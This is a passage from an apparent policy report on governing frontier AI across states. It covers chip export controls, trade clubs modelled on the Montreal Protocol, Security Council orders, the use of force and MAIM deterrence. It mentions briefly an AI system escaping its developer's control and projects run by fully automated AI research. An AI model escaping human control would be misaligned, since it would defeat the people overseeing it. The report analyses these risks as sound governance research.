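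If the government was right about the danger, the order shows that a state can stop a dangerous hosted model within hours, as a safety regime would need to do. But it also shows how easily a state could misuse this power, since one letter, without published evidence, was enough to cut off users in every allied country. A foreign journalist who relied on these models could not have regained access by moving, because the order applied by nationality wherever she lived. She could still have used another company's model, but she would lose that option if a single regime controlled all of them.

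Other states can sometimes push back with chokepoints of their own. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them, and the United States suspended a rule extending its trade restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). The American suspension was set to last until 9 November 2026 unless it was extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

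This gives some protection against one state dominating everyone else, but only to countries with something to withhold. It is also a bad sign for safety, because if governments will trade export controls for access to rare earths, they may also trade away controls that are holding back a dangerous training run. And export controls can't restrain developers in the exporting country, where most frontier developers are currently based.

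### How long the lever lasts

China is the only country close to building a separate supply of AI chips. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, down from 5% in 2025. Chinese factories have to make advanced chips without EUV machines and are short of high-bandwidth memory. Reuters also reported in December that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

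Better training methods may weaken the controls sooner than growth in Chinese chip production does. Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's, a 25-fold gap. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, developers relying on Huawei's chips could, in about three years, match what Nvidia's customers do today (3^2.9 ≈ 25). The delay is probably shorter, since Chinese developers also have imported, rented and smuggled chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to meet an earlier version of the American rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive with far less computing power.

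Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company could divide a ten-gigawatt run among about two dozen data centres. Each site would be less conspicuous, but would still consist of large buildings full of new chips. Training over the ordinary internet, on small groups of chips in different countries, would be much harder to find. Epoch estimated that the largest such runs were about a thousandth the size of frontier runs, but were growing 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. Slow connections will probably prevent that, but a run smaller than those at the frontier could still be dangerous.

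Tightening the controls may also make them ineffective sooner, because each new restriction gives China more reason to replace foreign suppliers. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the regulator that had questioned Nvidia told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. Tracking requirements will probably increase China's distrust of foreign chips unless buyers can verify what the tracking does.

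Small permissive hosts will depend on imported chips for much longer, since none of them is likely to build its own EUV machines. The United States and its partners can now deny them chips on their own. But once China exports AI chips in large numbers, a host refused by the United States can buy from China instead, and denying it chips will work only if both governments agree to do so.

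## Trade restrictions and certification for states outside an agreement

Even if the United States and China together denied chips to a permissive host, the host would have broken no law. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. Under Article 35, a non-member state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. The second state in the opening case would therefore have no obligation to the other countries, even if all of them banned the company's training run.

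Members of an agreement can still restrict their own trade with states outside it. A state has no general duty to trade with another unless it has promised to, so members can agree to stop selling an outsider what it needs or buying what it makes. The outsider remains free to reject the rule, but it loses trade by doing so.

### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its negotiators faced both an externality, because a thinner ozone layer harms people everywhere, and regulatory arbitrage, because a CFC factory that closed in one country could reopen in another.

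The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, the text of the trade rule, required members to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members as of January 1990, and exports to them as of January 1993. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. But a state could keep trading with members without joining if it kept to the limits and supplied data to prove it.

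*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains why the trade ban changed states' choices. When only some countries restrict an industry, production tends to move to the rest, which gives each country a reason to stay out. The ban closed members' markets to outsiders, and those markets grew with each new member. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because members would benefit from carrying it out, by keeping production from moving to outsiders.

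A simplified version of the model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows how joining a treaty can become worthwhile once enough other countries have joined. Suppose each of eleven identical countries gains 1 from free trade with any one of the others and saves 3 by staying out of the treaty. Members and non-members put tariffs on each other, but each group trades freely within itself. If *k* of the other ten countries have joined, a country that joins gains free trade with those *k* and loses it with the remaining 10 − *k*. It is better off joining if *k* − (10 − *k*) > 3, which requires at least seven others to have joined, and better off staying out if fewer have.

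The same treaty can therefore attract every country or none. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators reduced the risk that none would join by delaying the treaty's start until at least eleven states, with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite evidence that early members caused others to join. The protocol started with 24 countries in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

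Barrett writes that members never had to impose the trade restrictions. The import ban formally applied from 1990, when many states were still outside the agreement, so he presumably means that no important state stayed out long enough for the ban to harm it.

Money also helped bring states in. Since 1990, rich members have paid poorer members' compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer countries also had easier limits at first. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the negotiators had agreed on the fund, so we can't tell how many states the trade threat alone would have brought in.

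Ozone was also an easy case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to a strong scientific consensus, reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett notes that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the replacements. An AI company that has to give up its next frontier model has no equivalent product to sell.

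### Trade limits on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts trade with non-members more tightly the more dangerous a chemical is. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe three lists:

| List | Example | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Banned since April 2000 |
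| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the end use and promises not to pass the chemical on |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation that implements it, credit the trade measures with promoting universal membership, but they don't show how many states joined for that reason. The organisation's annual report (OPCW 2025) lists Israel as having signed but not joined, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan as having done neither. Syria joined only in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a nerve gas attack. A limit on chemical sales probably matters to a country with textile mills to supply, but North Korea has stayed out for more than 25 years despite it.

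Enforcement is also imperfect. Members' declared exports often don't match the imports declared by the receiving country, partly because some traders and customs officers don't know the rules. Enforcement would be harder for AI models, because customs officers can't inspect a model sent over the internet the way they can open a drum of chemicals.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A ban on CFC trade affects only countries that make or use CFCs. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, examined a much broader penalty. Members of his club adopt a common minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. He modeled 15 world regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

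Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. With one, the results depended on how much the club demanded:

| Carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | A 3% tariff secured all the potential gains from cooperation |
| $50 | A 5% tariff secured nearly all of them |
| $100 | Some regions stayed out even at 10%, the highest tariff tested |

Nordhaus estimates what the United States would gain or lose by joining at a carbon price of $25, assuming that all other rich countries have joined. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff. The difference is the $15.6 billion it would lose to other countries' tariffs if it stayed out, plus the $36.7 billion it would gain as a member by taxing imports from the countries still outside.

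When the club required a carbon price of $100, cutting emissions was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. At medium tariff rates, the average carbon price across the world ended up lower than when the club required $50. Bourany (2024), using a newer model, likewise finds that a club can attract more countries only by lowering its carbon tax. The $100 result matters most for AI because giving up frontier AI would probably be a bigger sacrifice for a host than a carbon price of $25, so a modest tariff may not be enough.

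Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because countries avoid imposing tariffs mainly because they fear retaliation. In their laboratory experiment, some groups linked trade to a public good if at least one player voted for the link, while others needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. The groups that needed a majority tried the link less often, but they succeeded more often when they did and earned more overall.

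### Certifying states rather than companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, apply these ideas to AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Members agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. For example, it might license frontier training runs above 10^24 operations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
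3. The organisation audits each state to check that the laws exist and that its authorities can enforce them.
4. Members refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. They also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to those states.

National regulators would deal with the companies, while the international auditors would mostly examine the regulators. This should make it harder for governments to use inspections to steal each other's trade secrets. A poor country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it. States could also choose their own methods, as under the floor described earlier. But auditors who rarely see inside a company would depend on its regulator's honesty, and a host state that made money from the company might not be honest.

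In a stronger version, a state would have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Punishing an outsider usually harms the punisher too, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, a member that didn't enforce the restrictions would itself become an outsider.

That would also make mistakes and abuses harder to resist. Trager and colleagues think their system could cover harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety. Most bias rules should stay national by the test used earlier for worldwide bans. If the organisation added a rule on what chatbots may say about governments, a member that disagreed would have to punish states without such a rule or lose its own access to chips. Trager and colleagues want a broadly representative board to prevent political misuse, but a majority of the board could still favour such a rule.

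### Airlines and flags of convenience

Trager and colleagues base the proposal on aviation, shipping and the financial blacklists that a later section covers. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. ICAO can't ground an airline, but if the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country whose airlines want to fly to large markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

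Trager and colleagues note that there were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft engines and navigation also improved enormously in that time, so certification explains only part of the drop in accidents.

Shipping is a closer parallel to the problem of permissive AI hosts. An owner can register a ship in a country with which it has little other connection, often for low taxes or lax rules, a practice called using a flag of convenience. That country, the flag state, is mainly responsible for the ship's safety, but the ship has to enter other countries' ports to earn money. Under what is called port state control, inspectors there can board the ship, check its equipment and crew, and detain it until the owner fixes serious faults.

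In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in port. They now inspect ships more often if the flag state has a bad record, which gives owners a reason to avoid the worst flags. Members of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, must treat non-members' ships no more favourably than those of members, so staying out of the treaty doesn't protect a country's tankers when they reach a member's port. Barrett and Dannenberg think the treaty spread partly because coastal states had an incentive to turn away tankers that didn't meet its standard.

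Flags of convenience are still common. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage. Port inspections have made it less useful to register a ship in a country with lax rules, without taking away shipowners' right to choose a flag. Supporters of pluralism would want roughly the same for AI.

But a data centre, unlike a substandard ship, does not travel to the inspector. An official in an importing country can test a finished model but may learn little about how the developer trained it or whether the developer is also running a more dangerous one. A model that a company uses only internally would escape inspection altogether, as it would under the EU's market rules.

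### What an uncertified host would lose

Suppose the second state earns $3 billion a year from hosting frontier AI and sells members $40 billion of goods and services a year, including $1 billion of AI services. A ban on the AI services would cost it at most $1 billion. A 4% tariff on everything would cost it about $1.6 billion if its exporters absorbed the whole tariff. Neither is enough to make it turn the company away, but a 10% tariff, which would cost $4 billion on the same assumption, might be.

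Refusing to export chips would threaten the $3 billion itself. This looks like the strongest part of the proposal for small hosts, as long as the chip controls described earlier still work.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a shirt whose designer used an uncertified chatbot looks like any other shirt. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Barrett reports that experts found it impracticable and the members never adopted it. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where auditors follow certified wood from one company to the next, but AI may be used at dozens of stages in making a product without leaving a trace. Banning only the AI services themselves would be easier, but many hosts might accept that smaller penalty.

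Trade measures work best on governments that host AI for money. A government that wants the AI for its army, or to control its own population, may accept the loss of trade, as North Korea has. Such a government would lose less as AI gets better at producing what the country would otherwise import.

### If a great power stays out

Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, a cascade could follow in which other members stop enforcing the restrictions or leave. The same could happen if a large market never joined. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a club without either would have to refuse the AI products its own companies most want to use. The Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chipmaking machines and memory, but both depend on the United States for defence.

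Great powers sometimes give way to trade threats. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The EU then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President Bush needed to win in the next election. He lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start, as Barrett recounts. But steel tariffs were minor compared with leadership in AI. Barrett also warns that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that harsh trade restrictions in support of a treaty that outsiders consider unfair may start a trade war.

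Members may prefer to make an exception for a great power. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) points out that the Basel Convention restricts trade in hazardous waste with non-members. The United States never ratified the convention, but still trades waste with members under separate agreements that the convention allows. This does little harm if the separate agreements are as strict as the treaty. A similar exception for AI would leave the largest developers under whatever rules their own government chose, while small countries would have to follow the agreement.

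Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have had more similar interests in aviation and nuclear power than in AI. They suggest that a small group of states could start and expand later, perhaps with stricter rules for itself. Such a group could limit what its own companies and chips contribute to dangerous projects, but in the tipping model above, outsiders have no reason to join a group that starts too small.

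### World trade law

Nearly all large economies belong to the WTO, whose rules generally forbid members to ban each other's goods or treat some members worse than others. The rules allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health, if they don't discriminate arbitrarily, and for essential security interests. Trager and colleagues conclude that AI restrictions would probably be lawful if they reduced the danger and no less restrictive alternative was reasonably available, though they add that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all. An import ban on ordinary goods might be hard to defend, because a member could argue that withholding chips would achieve the same aim with less damage to trade.

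The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but found that the United States had discriminated, partly because it required every country to adopt essentially the US programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of those affected. The United States then accepted comparably effective programmes and offered to negotiate more widely, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban. An AI club would therefore face less legal risk if it certified any state whose rules worked equally well, whether or not that state had joined, as the Montreal Protocol did.

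WTO panels do not always accept the security exception. In 2022, they rejected the American claim that national security justified a later set of steel tariffs, because there was no war or comparable emergency in international relations. The United States refused to accept the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because it had too few judges. Even a final ruling against an AI club would not force its members to trade. At most, it would allow the injured state to retaliate with its own trade restrictions, which a great power could impose without permission.

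## Security Council orders, interdiction and force against states outside an agreement

Trade measures leave the second state free to accept the economic losses and keep hosting the company. Other governments that want to order it to stop have to go to the UN Security Council, the only body that can bind states without first getting each one's consent. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can decide that a situation threatens international peace, impose sanctions and authorise military force. In a sense states agreed to this in advance, since every UN member promises to carry out the Council's decisions. But nearly every state has joined, and the Charter has no procedure for leaving.

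A decision needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council could therefore order a small state to end a training run on its territory, but not the United States or China, where most frontier developers work. A small state backed by a permanent member would probably avoid such an order too. The Council has debated AI, most recently in November 2026, but appears to have issued no binding order on it.

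### Resolution 1540

The Council used to apply Chapter VII mainly to particular conflicts. In April 2004, it used Chapter VII to make general law on weapons of mass destruction, as it had done on terrorism three years earlier. Investigators had just exposed a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A briefing by Chatham House, a London policy institute, sets out three main duties that the new resolution placed on every state:

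1. Give no support to non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. Pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use these weapons.
3. Control the relevant materials at home, for example by guarding them and checking exports.

A similar order on AI would fit the opening case well, because the company is a non-state actor. The second state would have to ban the training run whether or not it had signed an agreement. But the order would not cover a government's own project, just as Resolution 1540 does not require states that already have weapons to give them up.

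Nearly all states have sent the Council's 1540 committee at least one report on what they have done, though some were slow. In Inter Press Service's *Gaps Remain in U.N. WMD Resolution* (2014), the arms control expert Tariq Rauf explained that the complex reporting format strained many governments' capacity. The larger weakness is that the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) requires "appropriate effective laws" but doesn't define them, and the committee can't punish a state that passes a law and ignores it. That may be tolerable if most states' controls make smuggling harder, but it would be much less tolerable for AI, where one host state with an unenforced law could be enough for a catastrophe.

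Many governments also objected to how the Council made the rule. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, the five permanent members discussed the American draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members or the public. India, which had no seat on the Council at the time, complained that the Council was taking on the power to legislate for everyone. The Council's fifteen members made law for the UN's other 176 members, whose parliaments had no chance to reject it.

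Defenders argue that a treaty would have taken years and that smugglers could have worked from states that stayed out. The Acronym Institute, another disarmament group, found that the final text met many of the objections and suggested that the remaining distrust may be more about the process than the outcome. It also pointed out that only the first three paragraphs, which say what "all states shall" do, create enforceable legal obligations.

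For anyone worried about permanent rule, the bigger problem is that such a law can be hard to repeal. If a resolution has no expiry date, the Council needs a new decision to end it, and any permanent member can veto that decision. A badly drafted AI order could therefore stay in force for as long as one permanent member found it useful. The Council could limit this risk, as a treaty could, by setting an expiry date for any later extension of the order.

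### The Proliferation Security Initiative

An order from the Council doesn't stop a shipment by itself. In 2002, Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the ship go because no law forbade Yemen to buy them. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the incident helped lead to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003. PSI participants promise to help each other intercept weapons of mass destruction and related materials.

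The PSI is a very loose international arrangement that has no secretariat and creates no new legal powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, 105 countries and the Holy See were participating by June 2018, up from eleven countries at the start, though some were much more active than others. China, India and Indonesia had not joined.

Participants can search ships in their own ports under their own laws. On the high seas, a warship usually needs the flag state's permission to board a foreign merchant ship, with exceptions such as piracy. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. ratification of UNCLOS will not undermine Proliferation Security Initiative* notes that the United States has signed boarding agreements with several flag states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. So even flag-of-convenience states can cooperate when the cargo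 is dangerous enough. But if the flag state is itself the seller, as North Korea often was, it can refuse.

A similar initiative for AI could help catch smuggled chips, which have to pass through ports and airports, but it could not stop a developer from sending a model's weights abroad electronically.

### Four states outside the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, accepts five nuclear-armed states, the same five that hold vetoes on the Security Council. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Five more states have acquired them outside the treaty. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The remaining four states still have theirs, and other countries have treated each one differently.

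| State | Relation to the NPT | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | No UN sanctions | Keeps an arsenal that it neither confirms nor denies |
| India | Never joined | American sanctions after tests in 1998, lifted by 2001; exemption from nuclear trade limits in 2008 | Keeps its weapons, but lets inspectors into many civilian reactors |
| Pakistan | Never joined | American sanctions from 1990, waived in 2001; no exemption | Keeps its weapons and buys reactors from China |
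| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | UN sanctions since its first test in 2006 | About 50 warheads by 2025, according to outside estimates |

The United States dropped its sanctions on Pakistan when it needed help in Afghanistan, and it sought India's exemption partly because it wanted a partner against China. The differences had little to do with how dangerous each arsenal was. A state that hosts frontier AI and has a useful location or a large market could reasonably expect similar leniency if it held out long enough.

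Sanctions on North Korea were much harsher. The country's official exports fell by about nine-tenths between 2016 and 2018, but it kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia, by then a buyer of North Korean arms, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Pressure combined with an offer produced the best result. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief, and inspectors confirmed that it had done so. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later built up a larger and more highly enriched stockpile.

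The NPT has still done better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them now. The treaty doesn't explain all of the difference, because some of the other states never wanted nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's. But the same record would be much more dangerous in an AI agreement. The world has lived with four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT because other states can deter them from using their weapons, and nobody can deter an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

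### Strikes on Iraq and Iran

Most of the states that other governments have bombed to stop a suspected nuclear weapons programme were members of the NPT. Iraq was a member, and inspectors were visiting its Osirak reactor, when Israel destroyed the reactor in June 1981. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack had led Saddam Hussein to start the secret weapons programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria is better evidence that force can work, since it apparently never rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

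Iran was also a member. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft later joined the attack. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. But Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that a new war began on 28 February 2026 and that nuclear facilities were hit again.

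Inspectors have known less since the strikes than they did before. Their estimate, dating from 13 June 2025, was that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In September 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported in November that the only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

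On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran says normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to the state media report *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (Press TV, 2026). Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but a government that expects more air strikes has an obvious reason not to reveal what survived the last ones.

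Attacking a data centre could cause the same uncertainty, because the developer could already have sent a copy of the model elsewhere, and the host would be unlikely to help inspectors look for it after an attack. The attack would still destroy chips, and a small host might need years to recover if suppliers refused to replace them.

Force can also harm the people pluralism is meant to protect. Iranian police said they had arrested 21,000 suspects during the twelve-day war of June 2025. If other states bombed the country that shelters the journalist, its government might start treating foreigners like her as spies.

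### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Iraq and Iran could not stop the attacks or answer them in kind, but the United States and China could. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for such rivals. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state threatens to disable any project through which another seeks dominance, so none dares to start one. The argument goes roughly like this:

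1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, the others would be in danger anyway.
2. Rivals can see such a project in time, because it needs huge data centres and most AI companies guard their secrets poorly (visibility).
3. They can disable it or delay it considerably (reach).
4. They can do so in steps, starting with mild ones, without starting a general war (limited escalation).
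5. A state that expects this will hold back or negotiate.

Their main example of a project worth stopping is AI research that runs without human involvement, which is close to what the company in the opening case wants to do.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a case in which the United States leads and China makes the threats. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would do enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The inputs are personal judgements, but breaking the estimate into steps shows that MAIM can fail at any of several points.

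Most critics first question whether governments can see what rival AI projects are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that foreign governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. A government might also mistake an ordinary cloud project for a bid for dominance. Suppose it watches fifty large projects, one of which is a real bid. If its analysts recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of the other projects, they would expect 0.9 correct alarms and about 2.5 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

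*Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that using threats to demand inspections is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to act on a red line that it can't yet monitor. The essay, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement on superintelligence, also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. In the war games its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both continued to develop AI more slowly.

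In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. If projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider such deterrence dangerously unstable.

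Mazarr also objects to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models part of this difference. In a nuclear stand-off, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, *D* is the damage if it does respond, and *I* is the loss from the strike itself. With *π* = 0.9, *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122. If *D* is ten times larger, the prize must exceed about 1,122, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser can't retaliate, and a larger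 possible disaster does not discourage the leader.

### The replies to the critics

Hendrycks accepts that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM depends on disabling a project early, so it needs neither retaliation nor certainty about who was responsible. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least adds warnings, gradual steps and talks. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a vague red line can deter, since no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

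The reply about vague red lines is only partly convincing. An attack on a power grid is easy to recognise, but developers automate their research gradually, and by the autumn of 2026 AI systems were already doing a good deal of it. If fully automated research is the red line, it's hard to say when a company has crossed it.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's continuing effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Since then there has been another war, and inspectors still can't find Iran's uranium. If anything, the comparison now helps their critics, especially since Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

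Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would make its own harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker would have less to gain. This approach would probably make war less likely, but it would also make a reckless project harder to stop. It also relies on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly.

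MAIM can be seen as coordination without a central authority. It has no world regulator to capture, and it gives no government new power over another country's journalists. But only a few states have the means to take part, and the others would have to accept their decisions. It would also be stable only if rivals could see enough of each other's work to avoid false alarms, which in practice means inspections and agreed limits. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe deterrence as a path towards verification. Without verification, MAIM looks more like an unstable stand-off than coordination.

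Force is most practical against a small host like the second state in the opening case, which could do little to threaten a great power in return, and least practical against the states where most frontier AI is built. Governments will notice this difference. North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody has bombed its reactors, which gives a nervous host a reason to seek its own deterrent.

### Who may judge the danger

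A state that stays out of a treaty must still follow customary law, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as obligatory. One such rule requires states to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to others from their territory. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that damaged farms in the United States. In 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that a similar duty to protect the climate applies even to states outside the climate treaties. So refusing to join an AI agreement would not entitle a state to endanger others. But other states may respond to a breach only with peaceful measures, such as suspending their own obligations to the state that committed it.

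The Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Council's authority. Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. A training run that might go wrong next year is neither an actual nor an imminent armed attack. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 to justify the use of force in their draft agreement. Members would promise not to treat such action as aggression, but they can't make that promise for a non-member, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

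The draft requires an attacking state to explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and bars it from annexing territory or changing the government. The Executive Council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but only afterward. The United States and China would each have a veto on that council, so it could hardly rule against either of them.

Governments that want to use force are poor judges of the danger. In March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later and never found the weapons they had warned about. An AI agreement could let inspectors independent of both sides judge the facts and publish their evidence before anyone votes on force, so that the host state has a chance to respond, perhaps by letting the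 inspectors in.

This would take time, and an AI emergency might leave very little. It also doesn't settle what should happen if the evidence is good but a permanent member vetoes action anyway. Some people would then accept an illegal strike as the lesser evil, much as some accepted NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which the Council never authorised. Others would say that if a state may bomb whatever it considers a threat to humanity, the strongest state will soon decide what counts as a threat. The first view seems more persuasive when the target is a small state hosting work that really could cause a global disaster. It is much weaker between nuclear powers, where the strike itself could cause the disaster.

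## How coordinated pressure changed financial havens

Governments have also changed the behaviour of permissive hosts without using force, and they have tried longest in finance. A financial haven is a jurisdiction that attracts foreigners' money with secrecy, low taxes or lax rules. Like the second state in the opening case, it earns fees from an activity that does most of its harm in other countries, to victims of crime and to governments that lose tax revenue. Since 2000, rich states have pressured dozens of havens into changing their laws. The havens kept their own governments, courts and borders, so their experience is the fullest test of whether outsiders can control a permissive host without ruling it.

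### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The G7 group of rich democracies created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. It now has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies. The system works like this:

1. FATF writes the standards. For example, banks must find out who really owns an account and report suspicious payments.
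2. Experts from other countries evaluate each jurisdiction roughly once a decade. They read its laws, visit, and judge how well the laws work. FATF calls this a mutual evaluation.
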